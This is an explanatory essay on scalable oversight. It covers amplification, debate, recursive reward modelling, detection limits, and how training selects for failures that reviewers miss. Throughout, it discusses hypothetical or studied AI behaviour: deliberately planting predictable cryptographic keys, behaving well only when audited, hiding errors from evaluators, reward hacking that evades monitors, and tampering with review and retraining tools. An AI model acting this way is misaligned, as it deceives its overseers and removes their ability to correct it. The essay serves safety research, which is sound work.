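# Guarantees Against Undetected Failures in Scalable Oversight of AI

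## What would it take to guarantee that an AI has no undetected failures?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising an AI on work its supervisors cannot judge unaided. Its best-known methods, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind set out in 2018, give the supervisor help from other AIs. The supervisor, usually called the overseer, is the person, AI or team of both that judges a model's behaviour and supplies its training signal. An undetected failure is harmful behaviour that the overseer's checks do not flag. Good oversight can make such failures rarer, but a guarantee that there are none is much more demanding, because the overseer would have to rule out even kinds of failure it cannot detect.

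Suppose a payments company has an AI model write most of its code. Engineers read and test every change before it goes live, then approve or reject it. They are good at catching crashes, missing permission checks and slow database queries. But some of the code generates the secret keys that protect customers' accounts, and a clever programmer can write a key generator whose output looks random to everyone except a person with one extra piece of information, who can work out every key. The reviewers cannot recognise that the keys are predictable, and would approve such a change as readily as a sound one. Their detection probability for this flaw (the chance that a check flags the flaw when the change contains it) is about zero, which makes predictable keys a blind spot.

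### Training on the reviewers' verdicts

The blind spot does more damage than letting one bad change through, because the company also trains the model on its reviewers' judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes the standard arrangement. A user gives feedback on the AI's behaviour without having to demonstrate the task. A second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the AI towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

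All this assumes, as Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. An engineer who could not have written a fast sorting routine can still check whether the list comes out sorted. They make an exception for tasks where the AI outputs only a yes or a no, since checking the answer may then be as hard as working it out, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier.

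The assumption fails for the key generator. The reviewers approve the flawed version, so training does not discourage it, and if it is shorter or faster than the sound version, training favours it.

The problem is wider than cryptography. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe some tasks, such as managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do them nor understand enough of what is happening to judge an AI that does. Waiting for outcomes gives very slow feedback, so developers tend to use a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. An AI that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may maintain false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

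In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, that paper's first author describes what reviewers lose if they reject whatever they do not understand. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things the AI might have done. This dilemma gets worse as models improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between AI and overseer widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

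### Overseers made partly of AIs

Christiano's proposal is to let the overseer grow along with the model. One line describes the loop:

$$A[n+1] = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A[n]))$$

Here H is the human and A[n] is the model after n rounds of training. At the payments company it would go like this.

1. The company trains a weak first model, A[0], to answer small questions about code roughly as H would.
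2. H takes on a question that is too big for one person, such as whether a new login system is safe to ship. H splits it into smaller questions (which inputs can reach this function? what happens if the network drops here?), gives each to a separate copy of A[0], reads the answers and puts together a verdict. This is amplification. The team of H and the copies is slow and expensive, but it should do better than H or A[0] alone.
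3. The company trains a fast new model, A[1], either to give directly the answers that the team would give or to produce work that the team approves of. This is distillation.
4. H goes back to step 2 with copies of A[1], and can now take on harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the version in which the model learns to predict the team's answers on five toy problems, including finding the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned all five with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on the correct answers, which is a decent result for a method that wasn't given those answers. But a hand-coded algorithm stood in for H and did all the splitting. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. The experiments also didn't involve a model that was concealing anything.

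The hope is that each round's overseer can keep the next model honest. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an explainer on Christiano's programme, describes a new model that is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified team, which audits it at random and penalises any subversion it finds. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examines a similar scheme and concludes that the resulting model's safety depends on whether such an overseer could detect deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. The team at the payments company would therefore have to notice predictable keys, even if it were brilliant at reviewing ordinary code.

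In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues write that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each smaller question, while in a debate the answers come from debaters trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. The company might have one AI defend a code change and reward another for convincing the reviewer that the change is flawed. If the second AI knows about the predictable key, it has a reason to mention it.

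In recursive reward modelling, the third scheme, AIs that people have already trained help them evaluate the next one. Leike and colleagues propose that agent A[k−1] help the user judge agent A[k], and so on up to tasks that the user could not judge directly. The company could first train an agent on a narrow job whose results its engineers can check, such as tracing where each random number in a program comes from, and then use that agent's reports when grading the model that writes the code. Leike and colleagues present recursive reward modelling as a research direction that is not guaranteed to succeed.

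### Four ways to miss a failure

"The reviewers missed it" can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The failure may never have arisen in testing. Suppose the model writes sound key generators in every trial, and writes a predictable one only when the request mentions a certain brand of chip that no tester thought to include. Companies employ red teams, testers whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, to look for exactly this. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process D that produces inputs x, and considers the probability

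$$\mathbb{P}_{D}(C(M(x)))$$

that the model M, given such an input, does something that counts as a catastrophe (C). A red team that comes back empty-handed may still have had a small chance of success. There are also cases that nobody can stage. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives central place to the problem that an AI must turn down catastrophically dangerous options even though its developers cannot safely test for this directly. The payments company can hardly hand the model real control over every customer's money to see what it does.

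The failure may also have arisen in testing, but the overseer could not judge it. When the predictable generator came up in testing, the engineers read every line and approved it because they did not know that such a trick exists. More tests would only have led to more approvals, though a specialist in cryptography might have caught it.

Sometimes even the specialist would have missed the failure, because nobody showed the overseer the evidence that would reveal it. For example, the generator might use a long fixed number. The keys are safe if the model picked that number at random, but not if it worked backwards from a secret. Reviewers can't tell which happened, because they see the number in the code but not the computation inside the model that produced it. Informed oversight is the task of giving an overseer access to what the model knows about its own action. Christiano's programme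 would train the model to answer questions, to any level of detail, about why it acted as it did, but the FAQ describes producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary thinking as a major open problem.

Finally, the overseer may know exactly what to look for and have all the code, yet be unable to find the flaw because the search would take an infeasible amount of computation. Someone who already has the secret behind the fixed number could demonstrate the flaw in seconds, but recovering that secret could mean solving a mathematical problem that all the computers on Earth couldn't solve within the company's lifetime.

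### What the guarantee would say

Suppose the company sends the model 10,000 tasks a year and wants a guarantee about the results. It could ask for at least three kinds.

- An average-case guarantee is a bound on how badly the model does on average over a stated distribution of tasks. For example: on tasks like last year's, no more than 1% of its changes contain a flaw.
- A worst-case guarantee is a promise that the model never fails in a stated way on any input in a stated range. For example: no request that an engineer could type will ever lead it to write a predictable key generator.
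- An online guarantee is a bound on total loss over a sequence of tasks while the model keeps learning from feedback, even if the mix of tasks changes along the way. Theorists usually state the bound as a shortfall against some reference model, but a plain count will do here: no more than 150 flawed changes in the year.

A model can meet one of these and break another. A model given the same kind of work as last year might produce 60 changes with ordinary bugs and one with a predictable key. Its flaw rate would be 0.61%, well inside the average-case limit, but the predictable key would break the worst-case promise. A more error-prone model might produce 300 buggy changes but have no way to introduce a predictable key generator, because the company makes it use a secure generator written by outside experts. That model would exceed the average-case limit but keep the worst-case promise.

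Suppose the company starts making software for card terminals in March, which is work unlike any of last year's tasks. The average-case guarantee doesn't cover this work, because it applies only to tasks like last year's. The model gets 60 of its first 300 terminal changes wrong. The engineers correct the mistakes, the company retrains the model on the corrections, and the model makes 58 more mistakes over the remaining 9,700 tasks. The total is 118, so the online guarantee holds, but it would also hold if one of those mistakes were a predictable key. The guarantee also depends on the retraining, so if the company freezes the model in April, the bound doesn't cover May.

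Which kind of guarantee is worth having depends on how much harm a single failure can do. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) associate good average-case performance with work in which no single action is catastrophic, and avoiding worst-case failures with work in which catastrophe is possible. For the first kind of work, Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* relies on something like an online guarantee.

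These tallies assume that someone can count every flaw. The company's reviewers would have missed the predictable key and recorded 60 flaws for that model instead of 61. The company could give a predictable key the same weight as 10,000 ordinary bugs, which would put the model far over any sensible average-case limit, but the reviewers would still have to find the key before they could score it.

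Leike and colleagues write that complete trust in an AI system is both impossible and unnecessary, and that developers need only enough trust to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. That standard is reasonable for much of engineering, but it does not solve the payments company's problem, because reviewers who cannot recognize predictable keys also cannot tell whether this year's model writes fewer of them.

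### Mistakes and malign failures

A model may write code that generates predictable keys because of a benign failure or a malign one. A benign failure is a mistake, though the harm may be serious. For example, the model may have copied a bad habit from old tutorials and seeded its random number generator with the time of day, without recognizing that an attacker could guess the results. In a malign failure, the model uses its abilities against its overseer's wishes and deliberately writes the generator so that its keys are predictable.

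Shah and colleagues make much the same distinction between mistakes, where the AI did not know that its outputs would lead to harm, and misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. One of their examples of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. They add that human mistakes have very rarely caused severe harm, partly because harm must be extreme to count as severe.

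Failures are harder to detect when a model causes them deliberately. Many accidental mistakes happen where reviewers are looking, but a malign model can choose to fail where they aren't. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of an unaligned AI whose proposed actions are checked by ten smart people looking for hidden catches. The AI will probably come up with something bad that all ten miss. A malign model may also choose when to fail. The Alignment Research Center points out that such a system might have an incentive to look benign during training so that it can do harm later.

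So a count of failures can be badly misleading. If the model writes three hundred ordinary bugs, the company has to make three hundred repairs, and the model learns something from them. But a single key that the model deliberately made predictable could give it access to the system that distributes the company's own software, including the tools its engineers use for review and retraining. If the model then tampered with those tools, the company could no longer correct this failure or any later one. A model that created such a key once in 10,000 tasks would still have a lower error rate than most human programmers.

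The line between the two kinds is not always sharp. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a model with an instinctive bias and a model that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. At the payments company, years of approval for tidy-looking code might bias the model towards whatever its reviewers fail to question. The flaws would then collect where reviewers miss them, even though nobody, including the model, planned it.

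## Why do clean checks not rule out a failure the overseer cannot recognise?

The payments company's engineers can't tell whether a model picked the fixed number in its key generator at random or worked backwards from a secret. Suppose the company is choosing between two models, one that picked the number at random and one that used a secret. Their code looks alike and gives the same test results, so if the engineers approve the first model's code, they will approve the second's too, however carefully they check.

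The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. The overseer's verdict depends only on the overseer's evidence.
2. A safe model and an unsafe model can produce the same evidence.
3. A guarantee must hold for every model that the overseer might be facing.

So any rule that accepts the safe model also accepts the unsafe one. Deciding doubtful cases by coin toss doesn't help, because both models would pass equally often. The engineers could reject every generator that contains a fixed number, but that would also reject the safe model.

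Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for tests of behaviour. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about how a model acts in every possible situation. They agree on every interaction that the test can produce and differ somewhere outside it. Any test record D is then equally probable under both:

$$P_{\theta}(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

In the proof, the probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the model's replies. These are the same under θ and θ′, so the conversation is equally likely under both. A bigger test suite covers more interactions, but the result holds as long as some remain outside it. The theorem assumes the pair exists, so it can't show that real models come in such pairs. Santos-Grueiro offers it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

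### Ways out of the argument

It is hard to deny that verdicts depend on evidence, since anything an overseer consults counts as evidence. But an overseer can often get more of it. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* has an example from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and seeing whether

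$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. So does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, whatever a the tester picks. The test's detection probability for 561 is zero, and a million repetitions are worth no more than one.

The Rabin-Miller test can detect more composites with the same number because it also checks intermediate results. If n is prime and the square of some number leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, then the number itself must leave 1 or n − 1. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1 but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67, so 561 isn't prime.

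The essay's main concern is an AI that tampers with cameras and other sensors so that the overseer cannot tell a staged scene from a real one. Its author hopes that some efficient procedure can always distinguish sufficiently different inner workings, but gives only about a 20% chance that a formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Under cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of inner workings would be impossible to tell apart in practice.

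Experiments can partly answer whether real models can form such pairs. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly marked an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied that it was one. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this. Because Santos-Grueiro built the model on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce one by accident.

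A model like this has to tell tests from real work, and that limits how differently it can behave. Let R be the setting (test or use, equally likely beforehand), Z everything the model observes, and V the largest gap between the two settings in how often it does any given thing. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the model's observations reveal about the setting. If the company makes its test requests so realistic that I is 0.0002 (in natural-logarithm units), the gap is at most 2 percentage points. That could still mean 200 of the year's 10,000 tasks. And a gap of zero would be no help against predictable keys, which the engineers approve in tests and in use alike.

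The company could instead narrow the class of models that the guarantee must cover, if it knows something about its model that the checks didn't reveal. For example, a model too weak to do the mathematics can't work backwards from a secret. Without such knowledge, a clean review doesn't even lower the probability that the model planted a secret. An engineer who believes before the review that one model in 1,000 plants secrets should believe the same after a clean review, because that result was equally likely whether or not the model had planted one.

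The company can also protect itself without recognising the failure. It can replace the model's fixed number with one it draws itself, which removes the secret if there was one. Or it can accept that some keys may be predictable and let each key open only one account.

### What a clean record does establish

Most checks aren't completely blind, and with those a clean record is worth something. Let p be the share of the model's changes that contain a failure and d the detection probability. Each audit then catches a failure with probability pd. If the company audits n changes independently, the chance of catching nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ. A 95% confidence bound keeps every value of p under which a clean record had at least a 5% chance of happening:

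$$(1-pd)^n \ge 0.05$$

When pd is small, ln(1 − pd) is close to −pd. Taking logarithms therefore gives npd ≤ ln 20, which is about 3, so

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{nd}$$

Suppose the company has audited 30,000 changes, three years' work, and found nothing.

| Detection probability d | Highest failure rate the record allows | Failures in a year of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
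| 0 | no bound | anything up to 10,000 |

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same arithmetic. If a failure shows up in a fraction ε of test cases, an evaluator needs ln(1/η)/ε independent tests to have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing it. With η = 0.05 and ε = pd, that is about 3/(pd) tests.

The most important assumption is that the audited cases resemble those that arise in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but driven in it on nearly every trip. Suppose that, at the payments company, the one brand of chip that makes the model write predictable keys comes up in 1 test in 100,000 but in 1 real request in 5. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests would never include the chip. By Srivastava's lower bound, any method of estimating the failure rate in use from those tests would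 be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average, either for this model or for one identical except for the flaw.

The company can partly address this by randomly choosing which pieces of real work to audit after the model has submitted them. But next year's tasks may be different, and so may the model if it is still learning.

The audits must also be independent. If the model copies one flawed template into 5,000 changes and one engineer reads them all with the same misunderstanding, the 5,000 audits provide little more evidence than one.

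The company also has to know d, which it can't work out from the failures it caught because it doesn't know how many it missed. It could have a cryptographer plant flaws in some changes and count how many the reviewers find, but that would measure d only for the planted flaws. An average over several kinds of flaw can also mislead, since d could be 0.9 overall but zero for predictable keys.

Access to the model's internals can raise d, but it doesn't change the basic problem. Srivastava also considers an evaluator who has samples from real use and a probe that measures what happens inside the model. The number of samples that suffices is proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the quality of the probe. Halving γ quadruples this number, and it grows without limit as γ approaches zero.

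### How training selects for what the overseer misses

So far d has been fixed, but it depends on which failures the model produces as well as on the reviewers, and training changes those failures. Suppose that 1,000 of the model's changes contain flaws before training. The reviewers always catch 990 of them and never catch the other 10, which are predictable keys, so d is 0.99. The company then trains the model on the reviewers' verdicts until the 990 visible flaws are gone. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but d for the remaining flaws is zero. An engineer who puts the old 0.99 into the formula after 30,000 clean audits will conclude that at most about 1 change in 10,000 is flawed, but the audits no longer support any bound on the share of flawed changes.

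This is the mildest form of the selection effect, where training only removes the flaws that reviewers see. The effect is worse when training also favours a flaw they miss, such as a predictable generator that runs faster than a sound one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that when an overseer provides the training signal, the model learns in part to exploit the overseer's weaknesses. A check that developers use only for evaluation faces less of this pressure, but some remains if they use the results to abort training runs or adjust settings.

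A model can learn to hide failures without wanting to deceive anyone. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's judgments, when those people see only part of what happened. In one of its examples, an AI installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second software package. It can switch off error messages for the second installation, and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the package, either the AI never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the errors. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error in it, so training will teach the AI to hide errors.

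Their main theorem compares the true value J of a policy (a way of behaving) with J_obs, its value as it looks to the evaluator. The two differ by the evaluator's average overestimate Ē⁺ and average underestimate Ē⁻:

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

If RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. Either the overestimate Ē⁺ is higher, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the underestimate Ē⁻ is lower, which they call overjustification. An AI overjustifies when it wastes effort on looking good, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail to convince a suspicious evaluator that it did the work. The theorem assumes that the same course of events always produces the same observations, that feedback is unlimited, and that people choose by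 a simple formula based on what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues regard the last assumption as optimistic because real evaluators are less consistent.

A natural remedy is to tell the training system what the evaluator could see and would have believed. Lang and colleagues show that this may still not be enough. Let G be the person's true valuation of every possible course of events. Even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the person's beliefs, the system can only narrow G down to

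$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

Here c is a harmless constant. The matrix B turns valuations of what happened into expectations based on what the person saw, and ker B contains the changes to G that leave those expectations unchanged. The set im Γ contains the valuations that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. In the driver example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI switched error messages off. The person's feedback therefore reveals only an average value for the two cases, and a system could fit it perfectly while placing an enormous value on success with the messages off. Two sets of human values can produce the same feedback, so the indistinguishability argument applies to them too.

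Sometimes no such ambiguity remains, and then small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and colleagues tested the remedy with a simulated evaluator on four versions of their examples. The remedy found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck, and ordinary RLHF found it in none.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes people's beliefs in terms of features they care about, because people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. The paper recounts an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A system that knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their praise to grasping and learn that grasping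 is good.

Two features, "passes the tests" and "has predictable keys", illustrate their theorem on when the ambiguity disappears. If reviewers never believe that any code has predictable keys, all their ratings are based on the beliefs (1, 0) or (0, 0), and the system can't infer how much they would mind predictable keys. It can infer this if they also rate a generator that passes the tests but that they know has predictable keys, because that rating is based on the belief (1, 1). More generally, the beliefs that people form across all observations must span the combinations of features that can really occur.

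Lang and Forré also show that a less exact model of people's beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every valuation and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows, and if no ambiguity remains in it. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary. Their theory assumes that the system can work out which features the AI's behaviour really has. At the payments company, something would still have to recognise predictable keys, which would be harder than learning how much the engineers hate them.

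### Experiments with people and with monitors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes failures harder for people to see. The models had about seven billion parameters and were small and old by today's standards. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators for this task had experience of reading and question-answering, and were given three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program, and could write and run their own tests.

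One reading experiment used a reward model trained on evaluations of similar arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences between chatbots' responses. In the programming experiment, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the reading experiments and 14.3 in the programming experiment, but the work was hardly any more correct.

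| Experiment | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after | Detection probability d, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 0.59, 0.35 |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 0.53, 0.30 |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 0.70, 0.52 |

The last column is one minus the share of wrong work that evaluators approved. With the general reward, continuing to use the old value of d in the audit formula would make the bound too low by a factor of about 1.8.

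The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought to write. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that other researchers had used to detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It scored 99.3% on the deliberate flaws, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but did little better than guessing on the flaws that RLHF had produced. A company that measured d by planting flaws could likewise get a figure that doesn't hold for flaws it didn't plant.

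Researchers dispute how much the experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so the reward didn't depend on whether a passage supported the model's answer. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

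Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward. When they used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two experiments, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

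The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes some oversight, but their 2024 paper doesn't mention it. The reading results are therefore poor evidence of how often RLHF misleads people when the right answer is available, but better evidence of what happens when the training signal can't reflect whether an answer is correct, which is the payments company's situation with predictable keys.

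Newer experiments use automated monitors, whose detection probability can be varied directly. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports training language models against lie detectors of differing quality. Some models were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries new answers and training reinforces those that score best. These models gave deceptive answers to the great majority of questions once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Deception rose much less with DPO, which learns from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers. This fits the selection effect, since a model that explores has more chances to produce lies that the detector misses. The 70% threshold is specific to that set-up.

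*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to the company's situation. The models it studies can earn reward by hacking, which here means scoring well without doing what the designers intended, and a weak monitor can detect only some of the hacks. When the researchers penalised the hacks it detected, the models ended up often hacking in ways it could not detect.

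The pattern of a monitor's mistakes can matter more than their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), training against simulated monitors with uncorrelated errors worked better than training against ordinary monitors, even though the simulated monitors were less accurate. A likely reason is that a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones.

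Developers may be unable to tell from the monitor how often a trained model hacks. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's chance events. The monitor's reading ended near zero both in runs where the model seldom hacked and in runs where it hacked almost all the time.

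## Does a guarantee carry over from one round of oversight to the next?

An overseer that misses a failure usually lets through one bad result. In Christiano's loop of amplification and distillation, each new model helps to judge its successor, so an overseer that misses a failure may also let through a bad overseer. If a model that plants predictable keys gets past the payments company's reviewers in round three, copies of it will answer those reviewers' questions in round four.

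Christiano therefore wants guarantees that every model in the chain can inherit from the one before. His essay "Two guarantees" proposes a pair:

- The performance guarantee: the model does well on average over some distribution of tasks.
- The control guarantee: the model never acts incorrigibly, on any input. A corrigible model is disposed to keep its overseer informed and able to correct it. An incorrigible one uses its abilities to mislead the overseer or escape correction.

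The control guarantee covers only incorrigible behavior, but it must hold even in the worst case. Benign mistakes count only against performance, while a model that deliberately plants even one secret in 10,000 tasks breaks the control guarantee. The company also needs the performance guarantee, because a model that declined every task would meet the control guarantee without doing any work.

Even the pair together may not capture everything an overseer cares about. Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's programme wrote them as a single score:

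$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p,\;a\sim\pi(o)}\big[f(o,a)\big]-\max_{o}\,c(o,\pi(o))$$

Here π is the model's policy, o is an input from the distribution p, a is the model's action, f scores that action, and c measures how catastrophic the model's behaviour on o is. The score treats each input separately, which doesn't suit programming well. One change might save a generator's seed in a shared file, and another might let every employee read that file. Each is harmless alone, but together they expose the keys made from that seed. Christiano replied that his schemes leave such problems to the overseer, who can allow for them when scoring each action, and that he aims to prevent only what he regards as failures of alignment. That is a reasonable limit on his claim, but it means the overseer must also notice when separate actions could combine to cause harm.

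### The argument by induction

Christiano would use a form of mathematical induction to show that every model has both guarantees. He would establish them for the first model and then show that each round preserves them.

1. The first model, A[0], has both guarantees. It is weak enough for people to check thoroughly.
2. If A[n] has both guarantees, so does the team that the human H forms with many copies of A[n].
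3. If that team has both guarantees, so does A[n+1], the fast model that the team trains.

The guarantee may already be lost in the amplification step, from a model to a team. A team that asks copies of A[n] a thousand small questions will get some wrong answers, so H must combine the answers in a way that tolerates a few errors. The team may also misbehave even when none of its members does. Suppose H asks one copy how to measure progress on security, and it suggests counting alarms per week. H asks another copy to reduce the count, and it raises the threshold at which an alarm sounds. Neither copy meant to mislead anyone, but the company now knows less about attacks on its systems. Christiano calls it tricky to combine agents without introducing new incorrigible behaviour.

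The distillation step poses a different problem, because A[n+1] is a new neural network that training selects for how well it scores. Even if every member of the team is honest, A[n+1] could have learned to behave well only when it expects an audit. Unless the team catches and penalises this, the control guarantee does not carry over from the team to A[n+1].

### The guarantee that Dai found missing

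Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, objected in 2018 that the two guarantees don't give the team that ability. The performance guarantee concerns averages, so the team can do very well overall and still miss an obscure kind of incorrigible behaviour. The control guarantee covers only the team's own conduct. It rules out the team deceiving the company, but a dishonest colleague can still fool an honest reviewer.

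Dai argued that the induction also needs a guarantee about detection. For every agent that the process may produce, from A[1] onwards, the overseer must be able to detect any violation by that agent of the control guarantee or of the detection guarantee itself.

The detection guarantee refers to itself because B will help to oversee its successor. Suppose the company plans three rounds. The team that trains A[3] must be able to recognise an A[3] that plants secrets. The team that trains A[2] must be able to recognise both an A[2] that plants secrets and an honest A[2] that would be no help catching a malign A[3]. The team that trains A[1] must be able to recognise an A[1] that would overlook either defect in A[2]. Each extra round adds a layer to what the company has to check at the start, when its AI assistants are weakest.

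A missing ability is also hard to detect. An honest model that can't recognise predictable keys may behave perfectly in every task the company gives it, and planting flaws tests only for the kinds someone thought to plant. And most of the agents in C don't exist yet. Christiano accepts that the range of questions shifts as amplification proceeds, so the loop needs a guarantee over a distribution that nobody can sample from yet. He thinks this is hard, though significantly easier than the full problem.

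Dai allowed that Christiano's performance guarantee might already include something like this, depending on which tasks it averages over. But as stated, the two guarantees don't imply the detection guarantee. An overseer with a blind spot can satisfy both and still train a malign model, so the induction needs another reason to expect the overseer to notice the problem.

### Repeating an imperfect test

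Christiano replied that an overseer could manage with much less than Dai's guarantee. He would give the team a task like "find an input on which the new model behaves malignly, if there is one". He says this literal request won't work and that finding a workable version is an important research goal. But a team that does such a task well on average will find a bad input with reasonably high probability when one exists.

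The company can then repeat the search. A 10% failure rate for the team means that one search in ten fails, which is very different from the new model failing on a tenth of its inputs. A failed search does no harm by itself, and a single success is enough to expose the model. Christiano hopes this will turn an average-case guarantee about the overseer into a worst-case guarantee about the model.

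This does remove one demand from the induction: the overseer no longer has to be right every time. But repetition helps only to the extent that the searches fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the company runs six tests on each new model and each test misses 10% of malign models. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six miss a given malign model is

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that 1% of malign models fall into a blind spot that all six tests share. For the average miss rate to stay at 10%, each test must miss about 9.09% of the others. The chance that all six miss becomes

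$$0.01 + 0.99\times 0.0909^6 \approx 0.010001$$

| Tests | Chance that all miss, if misses are independent | Chance that all miss, with a shared 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

With a single test the two cases look identical, so a company that knows only its average miss rate can't tell which one it is in. After three tests, more tests do almost nothing to reduce the shared blind spot. The company could estimate the overlap by deliberately building malign models and counting how often two tests both miss the same one, though the result may not hold for models that turn malign by accident.

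Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots because they learned from the same data. Telling them to search in different places would help with inputs that some copies happen to overlook, such as an unusual brand of chip. But if none of them would recognise a predictable key when they saw one, they can test the right input and still miss the flaw.

Others in the discussion worried about a model that spends most of its thinking on the task and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it is being tested. Christiano answers that the overseer can probe the model in hypothetical situations and draw on its internal state. He hopes that if the model has learned how to cause a catastrophe, explaining how won't be much harder. He also argues that if no overseer can do this job, no one can train a model that is certifiably free of malign behaviour. He may be right, but that is no reason to think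 an overseer can do it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later planned to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably small.

### The overseer that fails on one model

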